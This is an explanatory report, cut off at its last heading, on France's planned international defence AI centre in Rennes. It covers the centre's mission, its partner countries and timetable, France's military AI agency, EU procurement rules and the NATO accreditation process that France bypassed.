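# France's planned international defence AI centre in Rennes

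## What was announced in Rennes in November 2026

France plans to open the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID) in Rennes, the capital of Brittany, in 2027. Military and civilian staff from several countries are to work there on how armed forces choose, test and use artificial intelligence. The French armed forces ministry presented the project at a briefing on 12 November 2026. At a conference in Rennes on 19 and 20 November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden declared that they intended to join.

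The centre does not yet legally exist. The partners still have to draft the agreements that will set it up, and its funding was not final when France announced the centre. It began as a plan for a NATO centre, but France continued outside the alliance's scheme for such centres after NATO paused the creation of new ones, so it is not a NATO body.

### What armed forces use AI for

Armies now use AI to analyse images, exploit intelligence data, support decisions and organise logistics, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026).

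Image analysis helps with drones and satellites, which take far more photographs than people can look through. A program trained on labelled examples can pick out the frames that probably show a tank or a ship, and an analyst then checks those. In intelligence work, software can search, translate and group text, recordings and intercepted signals before a person reviews them. In decision support, it combines information from many sensors to give a commander a picture of the battlefield or some possible courses of action. Logistics means supplying moving units with fuel, ammunition, food and spare parts. A program might forecast what a brigade will need next week, or work out which roads can carry its trucks.

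EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the use of such systems has grown since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and that European forces get much of their AI-enabled software from American companies such as Palantir.

France has its own projects. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) described a partnership in which the ministry uses technology from the French company Mistral AI to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run Pendragon, a robotic unit. Another project, Arcadia, is a command-and-control system, which a headquarters uses to follow its units and send them orders. These uses carry very different risks. A lawyer can correct a badly drafted clause before anyone signs the contract, but a mistake in software that directs robots may leave no time for correction, so Pendragon needs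 much stricter testing than a contract-drafting tool.

*Interoperability* is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. Alliances have always needed it so that, for example, their radios use the same frequencies and one country's fuel hose fits another country's truck. AI adds the difficulty of judging how reliable another country's software is. Suppose that French software marks a column of vehicles in a drone image as hostile, and a Polish unit receives the report. The two systems need a common data format for the Polish one to read it. But the Polish officer also needs to know how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, and whether anyone has tested it in snow. Le Monde Informatique reported that ICAID is needed because allies have to understand how a system works, and how far they can rely on it, before they can use it together.

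### The briefing of 12 November

Three weeks before the briefing, the centre was still a NATO project awaiting the alliance's approval by Christmas, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026) reports that by 12 November France was presenting it as an international centre that would seek NATO's recognition later, which the ministry confirmed to the press.

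The ministry named Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien as the speaker in its notice for the briefing. Sébastien is deputy director of AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, which has its technical site at Bruz, just outside Rennes, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA enjeux de défense*. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told Euronews that France wants to work alongside its allies to master and adopt AI more quickly in support of military operations, according to EconoTimes.

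ICAID's first task is to build an international community around defence AI. Its members are to share what they learn on operations, spread good practice and anticipate changes in the technology. For instance, a navy that has tried a planning tool at sea could tell the others where the tool failed before they buy it. The centre covers the whole life of a system, from design and purchase to deployment and evaluation.

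Le Monde Informatique reported that reliability will be a major part of the centre's work because AI systems may feed into sensitive decisions in a multinational force. The staff are to work on methods for assessing AI products and on the conditions for deploying them. They are also to contribute to common *référentiels*, reference documents against which a buyer or tester can check a product. For a program that recognises vehicles, such a document might specify the kinds of image the program must handle, the errors testers should count, and the error rate that is tolerable for a given use.

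A country that joins ICAID would get methods, advice and contacts, but would still have to buy or build its software elsewhere, because ICAID will not itself develop AI services for armed forces. In France that remains AMIAD's job, and the other members have their own agencies and suppliers.

The plan is for at least 34 military and civilian staff, 17 of them French. If the four countries that came forward in November filled the other 17 posts, each would send four or five people. A staff of this size can write guidance, run working groups and organise trials. It could hardly test every AI system that the members' forces use, so the members would have to do most of the testing themselves, using the centre's methods.

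The earlier plan was for a larger centre. In May 2026, when Rennes was a candidate for a NATO centre, Defence24's *NATO chooses France for AI* put the expected staff at around 50. That figure is not strictly comparable with 34, which is a minimum.

### The challenge with staff maps

A competition opened in Rennes on the day of the briefing. From 12 to 14 November, eight teams, three of them foreign, worked on ways to use staff maps to improve military logistics. A staff map (in French, *carte d'état-major*) is a detailed topographic map that a headquarters uses to plan the movement of troops and supplies.

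An officer can learn to read such a map with some training, but to a computer a scanned sheet is at first only a picture. A thin blue line may be a stream or part of the grid, a place name may run across a road, and the symbol for a bridge may be a few pixels wide. Software has to identify the roads and crossings before it can plan a convoy's route, and missing one bridge can send the trucks the wrong way round a valley.

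The organisers wanted to try different technical approaches on a concrete operational problem, and Le Monde Informatique presented the challenge as a first illustration of how ICAID is intended to work. The challenge helps show how a centre that builds no software can supply a problem from real staff work, let teams bring their own tools, and compare what they produce from the same maps. Logistics was probably also a convenient subject for a mixed group, since a country can share maps with foreign engineers more readily than intelligence files.

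Three days is enough time to compare ideas, but far too little to find out whether a tool would work on a campaign, where bridges are down and maps are out of date. Allies would need that harder kind of testing before they relied on one another's systems.

### The conference and the four declarations

The conference of 19 and 20 November directly followed European Cyber Week, held in and around Rennes from 16 to 19 November. The organisers expected representatives of 22 nations to attend and work out how the centre would run and how its members would govern it. A week earlier, six allied countries had shown interest, but none had officially committed.

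Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden "officially announced their intention to join" the centre during what the ministry called its "first establishment conference". The Anadolu news agency quoted the ministry's statement in The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) and dated it to Monday 23 November. The German agency dpa had already reported it on the evening of Friday 20 November, in onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026), where the headline has five countries because dpa counted France. All five belong to both the European Union and NATO.

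A declaration of intention is much weaker than membership. It publicly records a government's interest, which makes a quiet exit slightly awkward. It does not oblige that government to provide officers or money, and cannot yet do so, because there is no agreement to sign. The participating countries are due to meet again in March 2027 to formalise their commitments. Until they do, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden are prospective members.

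Britain is not on the ministry's list. In October, La Lettre reported that France had the backing of Britain, Germany and Italy for the centre, which was then still planned as a NATO one. Germany and Italy have since declared their intention to join the version outside NATO, as have Poland and Sweden. There is little to conclude from Britain's absence, since supporting a NATO centre did not commit it to joining a different one, and a government may reasonably want to see the founding texts first.

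Other countries can still join. The ministry said that the initiative remained open to "like-minded nations", while Boero (2026), in *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes*, described it as open to allied armies. "Allied" would normally mean members of NATO, whereas "like-minded" could include friendly states outside the alliance. The difference matters because members are meant to share lessons from operations, and governments are selective about who hears them. The partners will have to decide who qualifies when they draft the founding texts.

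### The timetable

Press reports used "launch", "opening" and "operational" for different moments, and it is easy to run them together.

| Date | Event | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2026 | Briefing in which the ministry announces ICAID | France makes its plan public |
| 20 November 2026 | Official launch, at the end of the conference | A political start, with four declarations of intention |
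| March 2027 | Next meeting of the participating countries | Governments are due to formalise their commitments |
| Summer 2027 | Opening | The centre is due to start work in Rennes |
| In the course of 2027 | Full operational capability | The centre should be able to carry out its whole mission |

The summer opening comes from Reuters, via EconoTimes. The last line of the table is the ministry's goal, from its statement after the conference. *Full operational capability* is a military term for the point at which an organisation can do everything it was set up to do. A new organisation usually opens before that point, with some posts unfilled and part of its programme still only planned, so ICAID could open on time in the summer and still miss the ministry's goal.

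If the centre opened at the end of June, it would have six months to reach full capability by the end of 2027, or less than four if it opened in September. The ministry said after the conference that the next step was to draft the founding texts. Between late November and the summer, the partners therefore have to agree on those texts, formalise their commitments and find at least 17 people to send. Boero wrote only that the centre should become operational during 2027, an easier target than full capability.

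France has settled most of what it can decide alone. It has chosen the city, described the mission, ruled out software development and planned for its half of the minimum staff. Nearly everything that needs another government's agreement is still open: who the members are, how they will govern the centre, what legal status it will have and who will pay. Reuters reported on 12 November that neither the funding nor the international membership was final. The declarations a week later brought progress on membership. The ministry's statement, as Anadolu and dpa carried it, covered partners and dates but gave no budget. Only the alliance can grant NATO recognition.

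## The French case for a shared defence AI centre

French officials want allies to learn together, in peacetime, how to choose military AI, test it and bring it into service. Countries could then find out before combat how far they can trust one another's software.

In January 2025, almost two years before France announced ICAID, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, made part of this case to the defence committee of the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2025), the record of the hearing, he called interoperability an unavoidable constraint and said that defence AI would need a European dimension, at least in its industry. Geneviève Darrieussecq, the deputy whose question he was answering, went further, saying she feared very bad results for everyone if each country had to act alone.

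Rondepierre also gave the deputies reasons to move quickly. He said that he assumes every imaginable use of AI will happen, and that adversaries may not share France's ethical concerns. AI also spreads easily. Building a nuclear weapon requires mastering a complex technology, but anyone can run powerful algorithms on their own computer, and one motivated person can produce a large campaign of fake videos. France can hardly count on keeping such tools from its enemies, so it matters a lot how quickly its own forces start using them.

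The Ministère des Armées wants to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030, according to its press release *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). If ICAID opened in summer 2027, it would have about two and a half years before then.

Allies could learn from one another about procurement, for example. France's arms procurement agency, the DGA, is reviewing its contract clauses to make suppliers deliver open architectures, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). An open architecture would let the DGA add other suppliers' software later, including AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. A navy whose sonar has a closed design must go back to the manufacturer for every improvement. Sweden or Italy could copy the wording of the new clauses if they work, and if a supplier finds a way round them, the other countries would want to know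 before signing anything similar.

The problem is harder for ships and aircraft because they take so long to build. In the Ministère des Armées' 2024 interview *Bertrand Rondepierre*, the director said that nobody really knows what AI France's next aircraft carrier, due in 2038, will have. Its designers can still decide how people and machines will work together on board, and they can leave room for software that does not exist yet. Any ally designing a warship now has to make the same guesses.

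### AMIAD's task and its means

France created AMIAD on 1 May 2024. The ministry had already identified about 400 uses for military AI. But Rondepierre said in the interview that its ability to get AI into weapons systems had been "quite limited". AMIAD's job is to turn experiments into robust tools for the forces, according to AASSDN's *Innovation* (2026), a ministry text that an association of intelligence veterans republished.

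The agency reports directly to the minister. It works on AI inside weapons, sensors and robots, on AI for operations such as image analysis and cybersecurity, and on AI for office work such as personnel and finance. For decades the ministry had tended to leave such technical work to contractors. Rondepierre wants the ministry to have enough engineers to build some products itself, partly because outsiders cannot freely handle its confidential data, and partly so that France could carry on alone if it lost access to a foreign model.

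AMIAD has a technical site at Bruz. It also has researchers at Palaiseau, south of Paris, on the campus of the École polytechnique engineering school, where the armed forces minister opened their site on 4 March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). In February 2026, AMIAD and ENSTA, another engineering school, agreed to set up a joint laboratory for robots and drones, as Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées* reported.

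On 1 January 2025 the agency had 105 staff, including about fifty experts from existing ministry teams. Its target is 300 by the end of 2026, which meant adding about eight people a month for two years. That is slightly faster than in its first eight months, when AMIAD hired fifty to sixty experts. In March 2026 the ministry repeated the target but published no current headcount, so it is hard to tell how close the agency has come.

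About a tenth of the 300 are supposed to be military. These officers come from operational units, stay for two or three years and then return to the forces, where some will later make decisions about AI. ICAID could have a similar effect across borders. A Polish major posted to Rennes, for example, would go home knowing how the French and the Swedes test their software and whom to contact about problems.

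Around the time of the Palaiseau opening, ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* put the agency's budget at €300 million. The ministry plans to spend about €2 billion in total on defence AI by 2030. AMIAD does not control all of that money, because the ministry left many programmes, including the one for combat drones, with the DGA. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that he sometimes meets reluctance at the DGA.

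### What France has delivered so far

The French defence ministry's most widely used AI tool is an office assistant. The ministry launched GenIAl in late 2024 to translate, summarise and help with administration on its secure internal network, and more than 100,000 people have used it, according to *France's Military AI Ambitions* (Ourahli and Mennesson, 2026). Rondepierre told deputies that a chatbot was not an end in itself. Still, other defence ministries would probably like to know how the ministry made a language model meet its security rules and provided it to a very large workforce.

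AMIAD has also supplied the French cyber command with tools to detect fake images, videos and recordings in influence campaigns. Rondepierre said that some were already in operational use in 2024, but he would not describe them at a public hearing. For the army, the agency worked on defences against drones, including a gun with AI-assisted aiming. The army demonstrated the gun at an exercise on the Larzac plateau in southern France, which is still well short of equipping every regiment with it.

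Asgard, a classified supercomputer at Suresnes, just west of Paris, has been running since September 2025. Before it opened, the ministry had no machine that could process secret data on this scale. Rondepierre had told deputies that retraining a large language model for defence would use all the computing power he then had. Ourahli and Mennesson describe Asgard as Europe's most powerful supercomputer for defence AI. France controls its operation and the French company Orange manages the software, but the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise designed it, and its chips come from Nvidia, also American.

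AMIAD and Mistral AI signed a memorandum at the Palaiseau opening, and a framework agreement followed in January 2026. Such an agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it gives the armed forces access to Mistral's technology but does not itself deliver a finished tool. The two sides also do joint research on robotics, software that runs inside equipment, and models that handle images as well as text, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

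Rondepierre explained the arrangement with Mistral to deputies before any of this was signed. He sees no reason to have his own engineers build something that a company can supply on time, at the right quality and price. Mistral gains a demanding customer with unusual problems, such as working with hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light than the eye can see. He does not want Mistral to become a defence company, because that would draw it away from the civilian business that keeps it competitive.

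Arcadia, the command system, is further from use. The ministry showed it to the press on 29 September 2026, but it will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026). Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran back the project. France had hoped for European money for it but failed to get any. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reported that the successful projects brought together about ten companies from several countries, and that Arcadia was still too purely French.

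Pendragon, the robotic combat unit, is also still in development. The Ministère des Armées treats it as a chance to try a different way of developing military equipment, according to its *Note aux rédactions*.

In the 2024 interview, Rondepierre placed France "very clearly in the lead" in Europe, while conceding that countries reveal too little for a firm comparison. The projects support the narrower claim that France can teach others how to set up an agency, recruit engineers from industry, build a secure computer and put a language model into wide use, since it has done all of these. It has less to teach about AI in combat, because Arcadia and Pendragon, its most ambitious military projects, are not in service. France would largely be learning about that subject at ICAID, which is a good reason to want a shared centre but a weaker reason to lead one.

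### AI as an essential security interest

On 19 June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, opened a new building for AMIAD at Bruz and declared defence AI an essential security interest of France. She said this put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

The phrase has a legal meaning. European Union law normally requires governments to open large defence contracts to bidders from all member states, with set procedures and deadlines. The ministry said the decision lets it use exceptional purchasing methods allowed under European law. It did not name the provision, but this is almost certainly Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article allows a state to take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of and trade in arms, and to withhold information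 if disclosure would harm those interests.

AMIAD should be able to go straight to a supplier it trusts. Suppose a start-up has software that recognises a new type of attack drone. Under the usual procedure, the ministry might publish a call, wait for bids, compare them and deal with complaints from losing bidders, and by then the enemy may have changed the drone. Vautrin expects the decision to cut the time some purchases take from months to weeks and to bring in more start-ups. The ministry has put AMIAD in charge of implementing it.

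The EU's Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly, and a government that relies on it must be able to show that the measure was necessary. The ministry's definition is also narrow, covering AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force. Vautrin's list of benefits was much broader and included cybersecurity, intelligence and the preparation of forces. The definition clearly includes a targeting system and excludes an office chatbot, but it is debatable whether it covers a program that forecasts a brigade's fuel needs.

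The ministry says it aims to be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and to control the dependencies it accepts. France did not promise to make everything itself. Asgard is consistent with that aim, since France runs the machine and knowingly depends on American chips.

Five months after placing AI beside nuclear deterrence, France invited other countries to come and work on it. The two policies are largely compatible because they mostly concern different things. France can keep the code, training data and model to itself and still explain to a partner how it tested the model and what it would do differently next time. Allies already do something similar with secure radios, which follow common standards while the encryption keys stay secret.

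Test results are difficult to share because they reveal a system's weaknesses, such as losing its way when someone jams the satellite signal. An ally who relies on a French system needs this information to plan around those weaknesses, but an enemy could use it too. France has now given its officials a strong reason to keep such details to themselves, and officials in the partner countries will be inclined to do the same. They could agree to exchange results at a high level of secrecy, but fewer people could then read them, and the engineers who most need the results might not have access.

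Industry is a second source of friction. The exception lets France buy from a French start-up without giving a German or Italian competitor a chance to bid. Some French politicians want to go further. Frank Giletti, a deputy of the far-right National Rally, told Rondepierre at the hearing that European cooperation must protect French interests and guarantee the country's industrial independence. Partners may reasonably ask whether they are joining a common effort or helping France sell its products. Ourahli and Mennesson write that France wants to shape standards and become an alternative supplier to the United States and China. That is not improper, but it gives France a commercial interest in how the buyers' tests are written.

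### Why Rennes, and what the host gains

Rennes was an easy choice for France because many of the people the centre will need already work nearby. The cyber command moved into new premises at Saint-Jacques-de-la-Lande, on the southern edge of the city, in June 2025. AMIAD shares its site at Bruz with DGA Maîtrise de l'information, the procurement agency's centre for information systems. The site also has an expert centre for electronic warfare. The army's command for digital and cyber support is at Cesson-Sévigné, another suburb. Universities and companies in the area also work on digital technology, as Le Monde Informatique noted.

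Electronic warfare matters to an AI centre because drones are often given AI so that they can find their own way or turn back when they lose their radio link. Rondepierre said in 2024 that drones in Ukraine fly in a completely jammed environment. A test on a clear day with a perfect signal would reveal little about how a drone copes with jamming. In Rennes, ICAID's staff could ask electronic warfare specialists a few kilometres away what realistic jamming looks like.

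The location also helps with recruitment. Rondepierre told deputies that AMIAD chose Brittany because the existing facilities there let it offer engineers something different. AMIAD already runs a conference on defence AI during European Cyber Week, so foreign officers and engineers were coming to Rennes before France proposed a permanent centre.

Defence24 argued in May 2026 that hosting the centre would give France influence over how NATO thinks about AI in command, intelligence and targeting. But it was writing about a NATO centre. A centre outside the alliance's scheme would at first give France influence only among the countries that join.

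Existing NATO centres show how such influence works. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, a centre for military engineering is contributing to a universal adapter that would let different countries' floating bridges fit together, and a centre for cyber defence publishes material that helps countries coordinate the legal side of joint operations. Centres can influence armies this way without giving orders, because if enough armies use an adapter or a manual, the rest have good reason to adopt it too, along with the many details its creators settled.

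Half of ICAID's planned minimum staff would be French. They would know the local experts, and AMIAD next door could supply problems for trials. If AMIAD wrote the first draft of a centre guide to testing image-recognition software, the draft would probably reflect the equipment France has, the places where it expects to fight and the mistakes it worries about most. A Swedish officer could rightly object that the draft doesn't cover forests in winter well enough, but the French text would still be the starting point for any changes.

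The partners have some protection because they can refuse to adopt a guide they dislike, and France needs their agreement more than they need its guides. Arcadia's failure in Brussels suggests that France has reason to listen to them, since the project lost money for lack of foreign partners. The four governments could also ask for senior posts or a veto over publications when they negotiate the founding texts.

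### What AMIAD could do without a centre

AMIAD could get much of what France wants by making agreements with one country at a time. It already audits outside suppliers' software to check its security and find out exactly what is in it, and it could compare methods with a German counterpart now. If France and Germany planned to use the same drone, they could test it together and share the results only with each other. They have already worked as a pair on JEWEL, an initiative they announced in October 2025 to give Europe early warning of missile attacks.

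Two governments can also usually move faster than a larger group and tell each other more. Members of a group tend to share only what they are willing to show every other member. A French officer who would describe a weakness in a targeting system to one trusted colleague may well not mention it to representatives of 22 nations, the number the organisers expected at the November conference.

Rondepierre's experience suggests that sharing data will be hard. In January 2025 he told deputies that the ministry's intelligence, tactical and logistics data sat in silos under different levels of secrecy, and that the rules dated from when documents were on paper and kept in safes. His main task for that year was to find ways to join up this data. Five ministries are unlikely to manage this soon if one struggles to do it for its own services. ICAID will probably have to work mostly with methods, general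 lessons and data that nobody minds sharing, like the staff maps in the November challenge.

Bilateral agreements work badly for setting common rules. Covering every pair among five countries would take ten agreements, and among 22 countries it would take 231. France would need only four to cover the partners that came forward in November, but these would not cover a Polish unit that receives a report from German software. The four agreements might also differ. If France and Italy included images of half-hidden trucks in their tests and France and Sweden left them out, the same program would get two different scores, and an officer who saw only the scores could not tell why. The countries need to agree on a single document together, and someone has to keep it up to date as the technology changes, which a small permanent staff is well suited to do.

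A centre would also help countries that have no agency like AMIAD. A small defence ministry with three AI specialists has little to offer in a bilateral exchange. It could send one of them to ICAID, share its operational experience and get the work of the whole group in return.

The French case is therefore strongest on common methods and training, and weaker on speed, because AMIAD could start a joint trial with one willing partner while five governments were still negotiating the centre's founding texts. It would make sense for France to run trials that involve sensitive data with one or two partners, then bring to Rennes whatever it and its partners are willing to share about how they ran the trials.

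## The case for working through NATO, and why France went ahead without it

Before November 2026, France wanted the Rennes centre to join the 30 centres of excellence that NATO has accredited, meaning it has checked their expertise and formally approved them. They work on subjects such as cyber defence, military medicine and mountain warfare. The countries that pay for a centre own it and decide what it does, and it stands outside NATO's command structure. France already hosts such a centre for air operations in Lyon, which NATO accredited in 2008 according to its list, and another for space in Toulouse. Using this model would have given the partners in Rennes a template for much of what they now have to negotiate.

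### How a centre becomes NATO-accredited

According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026), a NATO-accredited centre must cost NATO nothing, follow its procedures, doctrines and standards, and not duplicate anything the alliance already has. Written agreements set out the centre's relations with NATO's two strategic commands, Allied Command Transformation and Allied Command Operations. NATO encourages the centres to work with partner countries outside the alliance.

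An applicant has to show expertise in four fields:

- Concept development and experimentation means working out a new way of operating and trying it, for example by giving one of two headquarters an AI planning tool and comparing their plans.
- Doctrine development and standardisation covers the manuals and technical rules that allied forces share.
- Education, training, exercises and evaluation might include a course for officials who buy AI, or an exercise in which the enemy feeds a system false images.
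- Analysis and lessons learned means collecting experience from operations and finding out why something failed.

France's plans for ICAID cover most of these areas. Sharing experience from operations belongs under lessons learned, the common reference documents under standardisation, and events like the challenge with staff maps under experimentation. France has announced less about courses and exercises.

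NATO Allied Command Transformation calls setting up a centre "a straightforward procedure". The steps are clear enough, though there are quite a few of them:

1. A country that wants to lead a centre, the framework nation, explains to Allied Command Transformation what the centre would study, where it would be and how it would help NATO adapt.
2. The country makes a formal offer to the chair of the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body, on which every ally has a representative. It can choose a subject from a list that NATO keeps for future centres or propose its own. The committee takes advice from both strategic commands. If it accepts the offer, it tells Allied Command Transformation to go ahead.
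3. The framework nation presents the plan to other allies. Those that want to join as sponsoring nations negotiate an operational memorandum of understanding, which governs relations between the centre and the countries taking part.
4. The framework and sponsoring nations negotiate a functional memorandum of understanding with Allied Command Transformation, which governs relations between the centre and NATO.
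5. The framework nation sets up the centre, if it does not exist already, and asks for accreditation. A team from Allied Command Transformation visits and checks it against a list of criteria, some mandatory and some "highly desirable".
6. The Military Committee endorses the result and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, approves it. Until the Council does so, the centre is not NATO-accredited.
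7. The Council may then grant the centre international status under the Paris Protocol, a 1952 treaty on allied military headquarters. The treaty covers such matters as which country's courts can try the staff, what taxes and customs duties they pay, and the protection of the headquarters' archives.

The Council decides by consensus, so a single government can block an accreditation. A framework nation can conclude the memoranda with only the allies that want to join, but accreditation requires all 32 allies to consent, or at least not to object.

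Countries normally set up a centre first, and NATO accredits it afterwards. The command-and-control centre in Utrecht was formally established on 14 June 2007, when the Netherlands and five other countries signed its memoranda with Allied Command Transformation. NATO accredited it on 4 April 2008, according to NATO C2COE's *About the centre*. It would therefore be normal for ICAID to open before NATO recognises it. Unlike the Utrecht centre, though, ICAID will probably open without an agreement with Allied Command Transformation.

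### The plan's progress through 2026

In May 2026, Defence24, citing a report by La Lettre, wrote that Rennes would host NATO's AI centre and that members were expected to formally approve it in early June.

That approval is very unlikely to have meant accreditation, because there was no centre yet for a team to visit and no memoranda had been signed. The members were probably accepting France's offer, which would have let the detailed work begin. Defence24's headline, "NATO chooses France for AI", was therefore premature.

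The approval had still not come by 22 October, when La Lettre reported that Britain, Germany and Italy backed the plan and that the new target for approval was Christmas. General Cyril Carcy, France's military representative to the alliance, and Rondepierre had won over the three governments despite early American resistance. The French version of the report, *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026), still gave 2027 as the opening date, although the approval had slipped by about six months.

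La Lettre's account fits Euronews' later report that the project began inside NATO's scheme. But La Lettre is the only source for the choice of Rennes in May, the support of the three governments, the American resistance and the Christmas deadline.

Support from three large allies would have helped France find staff and money, but NATO decides by consensus, so it could not have overcome an American objection. La Lettre's word "early" suggests that the resistance had eased by October, but not that the United States had agreed.

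By then the United States was leaving many of the existing centres. In January, officials described a Pentagon plan to cut American participation in NATO advisory groups (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The plan affected about 200 military personnel, and the centres of excellence would lose the most. Defence24's June commentary *The U.S. is sharply reducing its presence in NATO* reports that the Americans first meant to leave all the centres but settled on leaving about a dozen, including the ones for counter-terrorism in Ankara and energy security in Vilnius. Mostly, they are not replacing people whose postings end.

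The United States also gave up its role as framework nation of a centre for naval operations in Norfolk, Virginia. NATO Allied Command Transformation expected that the centre would be unable to carry out its mission from mid-2026, and has scheduled its formal closure for late 2027.

This policy is probably enough to explain the resistance to Rennes. A government that is withdrawing its officers from a dozen centres has little reason to welcome another. Even if it sent nobody to Rennes, Allied Command Transformation would have to assess the new centre and assign an expert to it. There may also have been a commercial motive, though this is speculation, since a French-led centre could write tests that American software companies would have to pass.

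On 12 November, Euronews linked NATO's pause to a review of its policy on the centres, an account that EconoTimes repeated. Only three weeks earlier, La Lettre had reported that a decision was expected by Christmas. Either NATO announced the pause in those weeks, or French officials already knew of it and hoped for an exception.

Waiting for the review to end would have been awkward for France because the conference in Rennes was only a week away. If France had told its guests that the project was on hold indefinitely, it could have lost much of the support that Carcy and Rondepierre had gathered.

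### What NATO is reviewing

The pause probably has to do with a rewrite of the two documents that govern the centres. The Military Committee's September 2020 policy defines what a centre is, how it gets accreditation and how it deals with the alliance. A 2022 document sets the criteria for accreditation and for the periodic checks that follow. In 2025 Allied Command Transformation led a review that merged the two into one text. When the command published its 2026 catalogue, the allies had not fully agreed on the new text, and it was to remain a draft "until further notice". The 2022 criteria apply until the Military Committee and the Council approve the new text.

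The link between this draft and the pause is a fairly safe inference, since the draft reviews the relevant policy and was unfinished when the year began.

If the inference is right, NATO had sensible reasons to stop. A centre accredited under the old criteria could fail its first check under the new ones. Each centre also adds to the workload of Allied Command Transformation, which carried out eleven periodic assessments in 2025, mostly by visiting. NATO would also find it hard to justify a 31st centre to allies who were struggling to staff the other 30.

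Admiral Pierre Vandier, the head of Allied Command Transformation, wrote in the catalogue of "a renewed focus on rationalizing resources" and asked the centres to share research and products to avoid duplicating work. At their annual directors' conference in 2026, participants discussed which NATO bodies most need the centres' help and how to get the centres' results into doctrine, exercises and planning (NATO C2COE, 2026). A future applicant will probably have to name a NATO command that wants its work. Vandier is French, but his command can only recommend a centre to the allies, who decide together.

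#### The centre in Utrecht

La Lettre reported in October that NATO was reducing its number of centres and that the one in Utrecht, which studies how commanders direct their forces, was set to close. The most likely reason is that it has too few members. Six countries signed the centre's memoranda in 2007. By April 2026 it had only three sponsoring nations, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United States, which all sent representatives to that month's steering board (NATO C2COE, 2026). If the United States left this centre too, Türkiye would be the Netherlands' only partner.

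The Utrecht centre was still operating in September, when it hosted the team that writes AJP-01, NATO's most senior doctrine publication, according to NATO C2COE. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists Utrecht among 30 centres and marks only Norfolk for closure. La Lettre may therefore have been describing a decision that the governments had not yet carried out or announced.

It is hard to tell whether closures would help Rennes. A smaller network might have room for a centre on AI, but the allies might instead decide that an existing centre, such as the one for modelling and simulation in Rome, could take on AI.

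### The case for staying inside the alliance

NATO was working on military AI well before France proposed a centre. The allies adopted a common AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. It commits them to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. Governability means that people can notice when a system behaves in unintended ways and can switch it off. The 2024 revision also calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, which is very close to the work France plans for ICAID.

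Several NATO bodies already deal with parts of the subject:

- The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which allied defence ministers set up in October 2022, brings together national experts to turn the principles into practical guidance, including a certification standard.
- The Science and Technology Organization coordinates research among the allies' defence scientists.
- DIANA, the alliance's innovation accelerator, supports start-ups and gives them access to test centres in many allied countries.
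- The Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon studies what went right and wrong in operations and exercises.
- A joint centre with Ukraine, which opened in Bydgoszcz in Poland in February 2025, studies the lessons of the war there.

NATO is also a user of AI, and in 2025 it bought an American system for its operational headquarters.

A separate centre could easily repeat some of this. Suppose ICAID writes a guide to testing image-recognition software while the review board is working on certification. One group might treat a missed tank and a false alarm as equally bad, while the other gives more weight to the missed tank. A Polish manufacturer would then have to run two sets of tests and might pass only one. The Polish defence ministry might also have to send the same specialist to both groups, because no ministry has many people who understand both machine learning and military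 procurement.

NATO's procedure is meant to catch such problems early. According to its *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2026), Allied Command Transformation checks that a proposed centre meets a genuine need, offers expertise useful to the alliance, and doesn't duplicate the work of NATO or another centre. The countries founding ICAID can make the same checks themselves, but nobody outside the group can require them to, and France wants the centre too badly to be a good judge of whether it is needed.

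Accreditation would also protect allies that do not join. An accredited centre has to make its activities available to every NATO country, so Estonia or Portugal could send an officer on a course without helping to pay for the building. ICAID's members, by contrast, can decide what to share with outsiders.

American officials have long worried about this. In December 1998, after France and Britain agreed at Saint-Malo that the European Union should be able to act militarily on its own, the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, asked the Europeans not to separate European defence from NATO, duplicate what NATO already had, or discriminate against allies outside the EU. ICAID raises all three concerns in a mild form. It stands outside NATO's scheme, its work overlaps with NATO's, and the five countries behind it so far all belong to the EU, unlike allies such as Britain, Canada, Norway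 and Türkiye.

The absence of the United States could be the most serious drawback. European forces plan to fight beside American ones. If an American headquarters sends a German brigade a list of targets that software has helped to compile, the Germans need to know how often that software is wrong, just as they would with a French program. American officers in Rennes could help them find out. Defence24's commentator argues more broadly that when Americans leave the existing centres, they take knowledge, procedures and political weight with them.

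In an April analysis, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly concluded that France must continue to work with both the EU and NATO because Asgard depends on American chips.

### How far France can answer it

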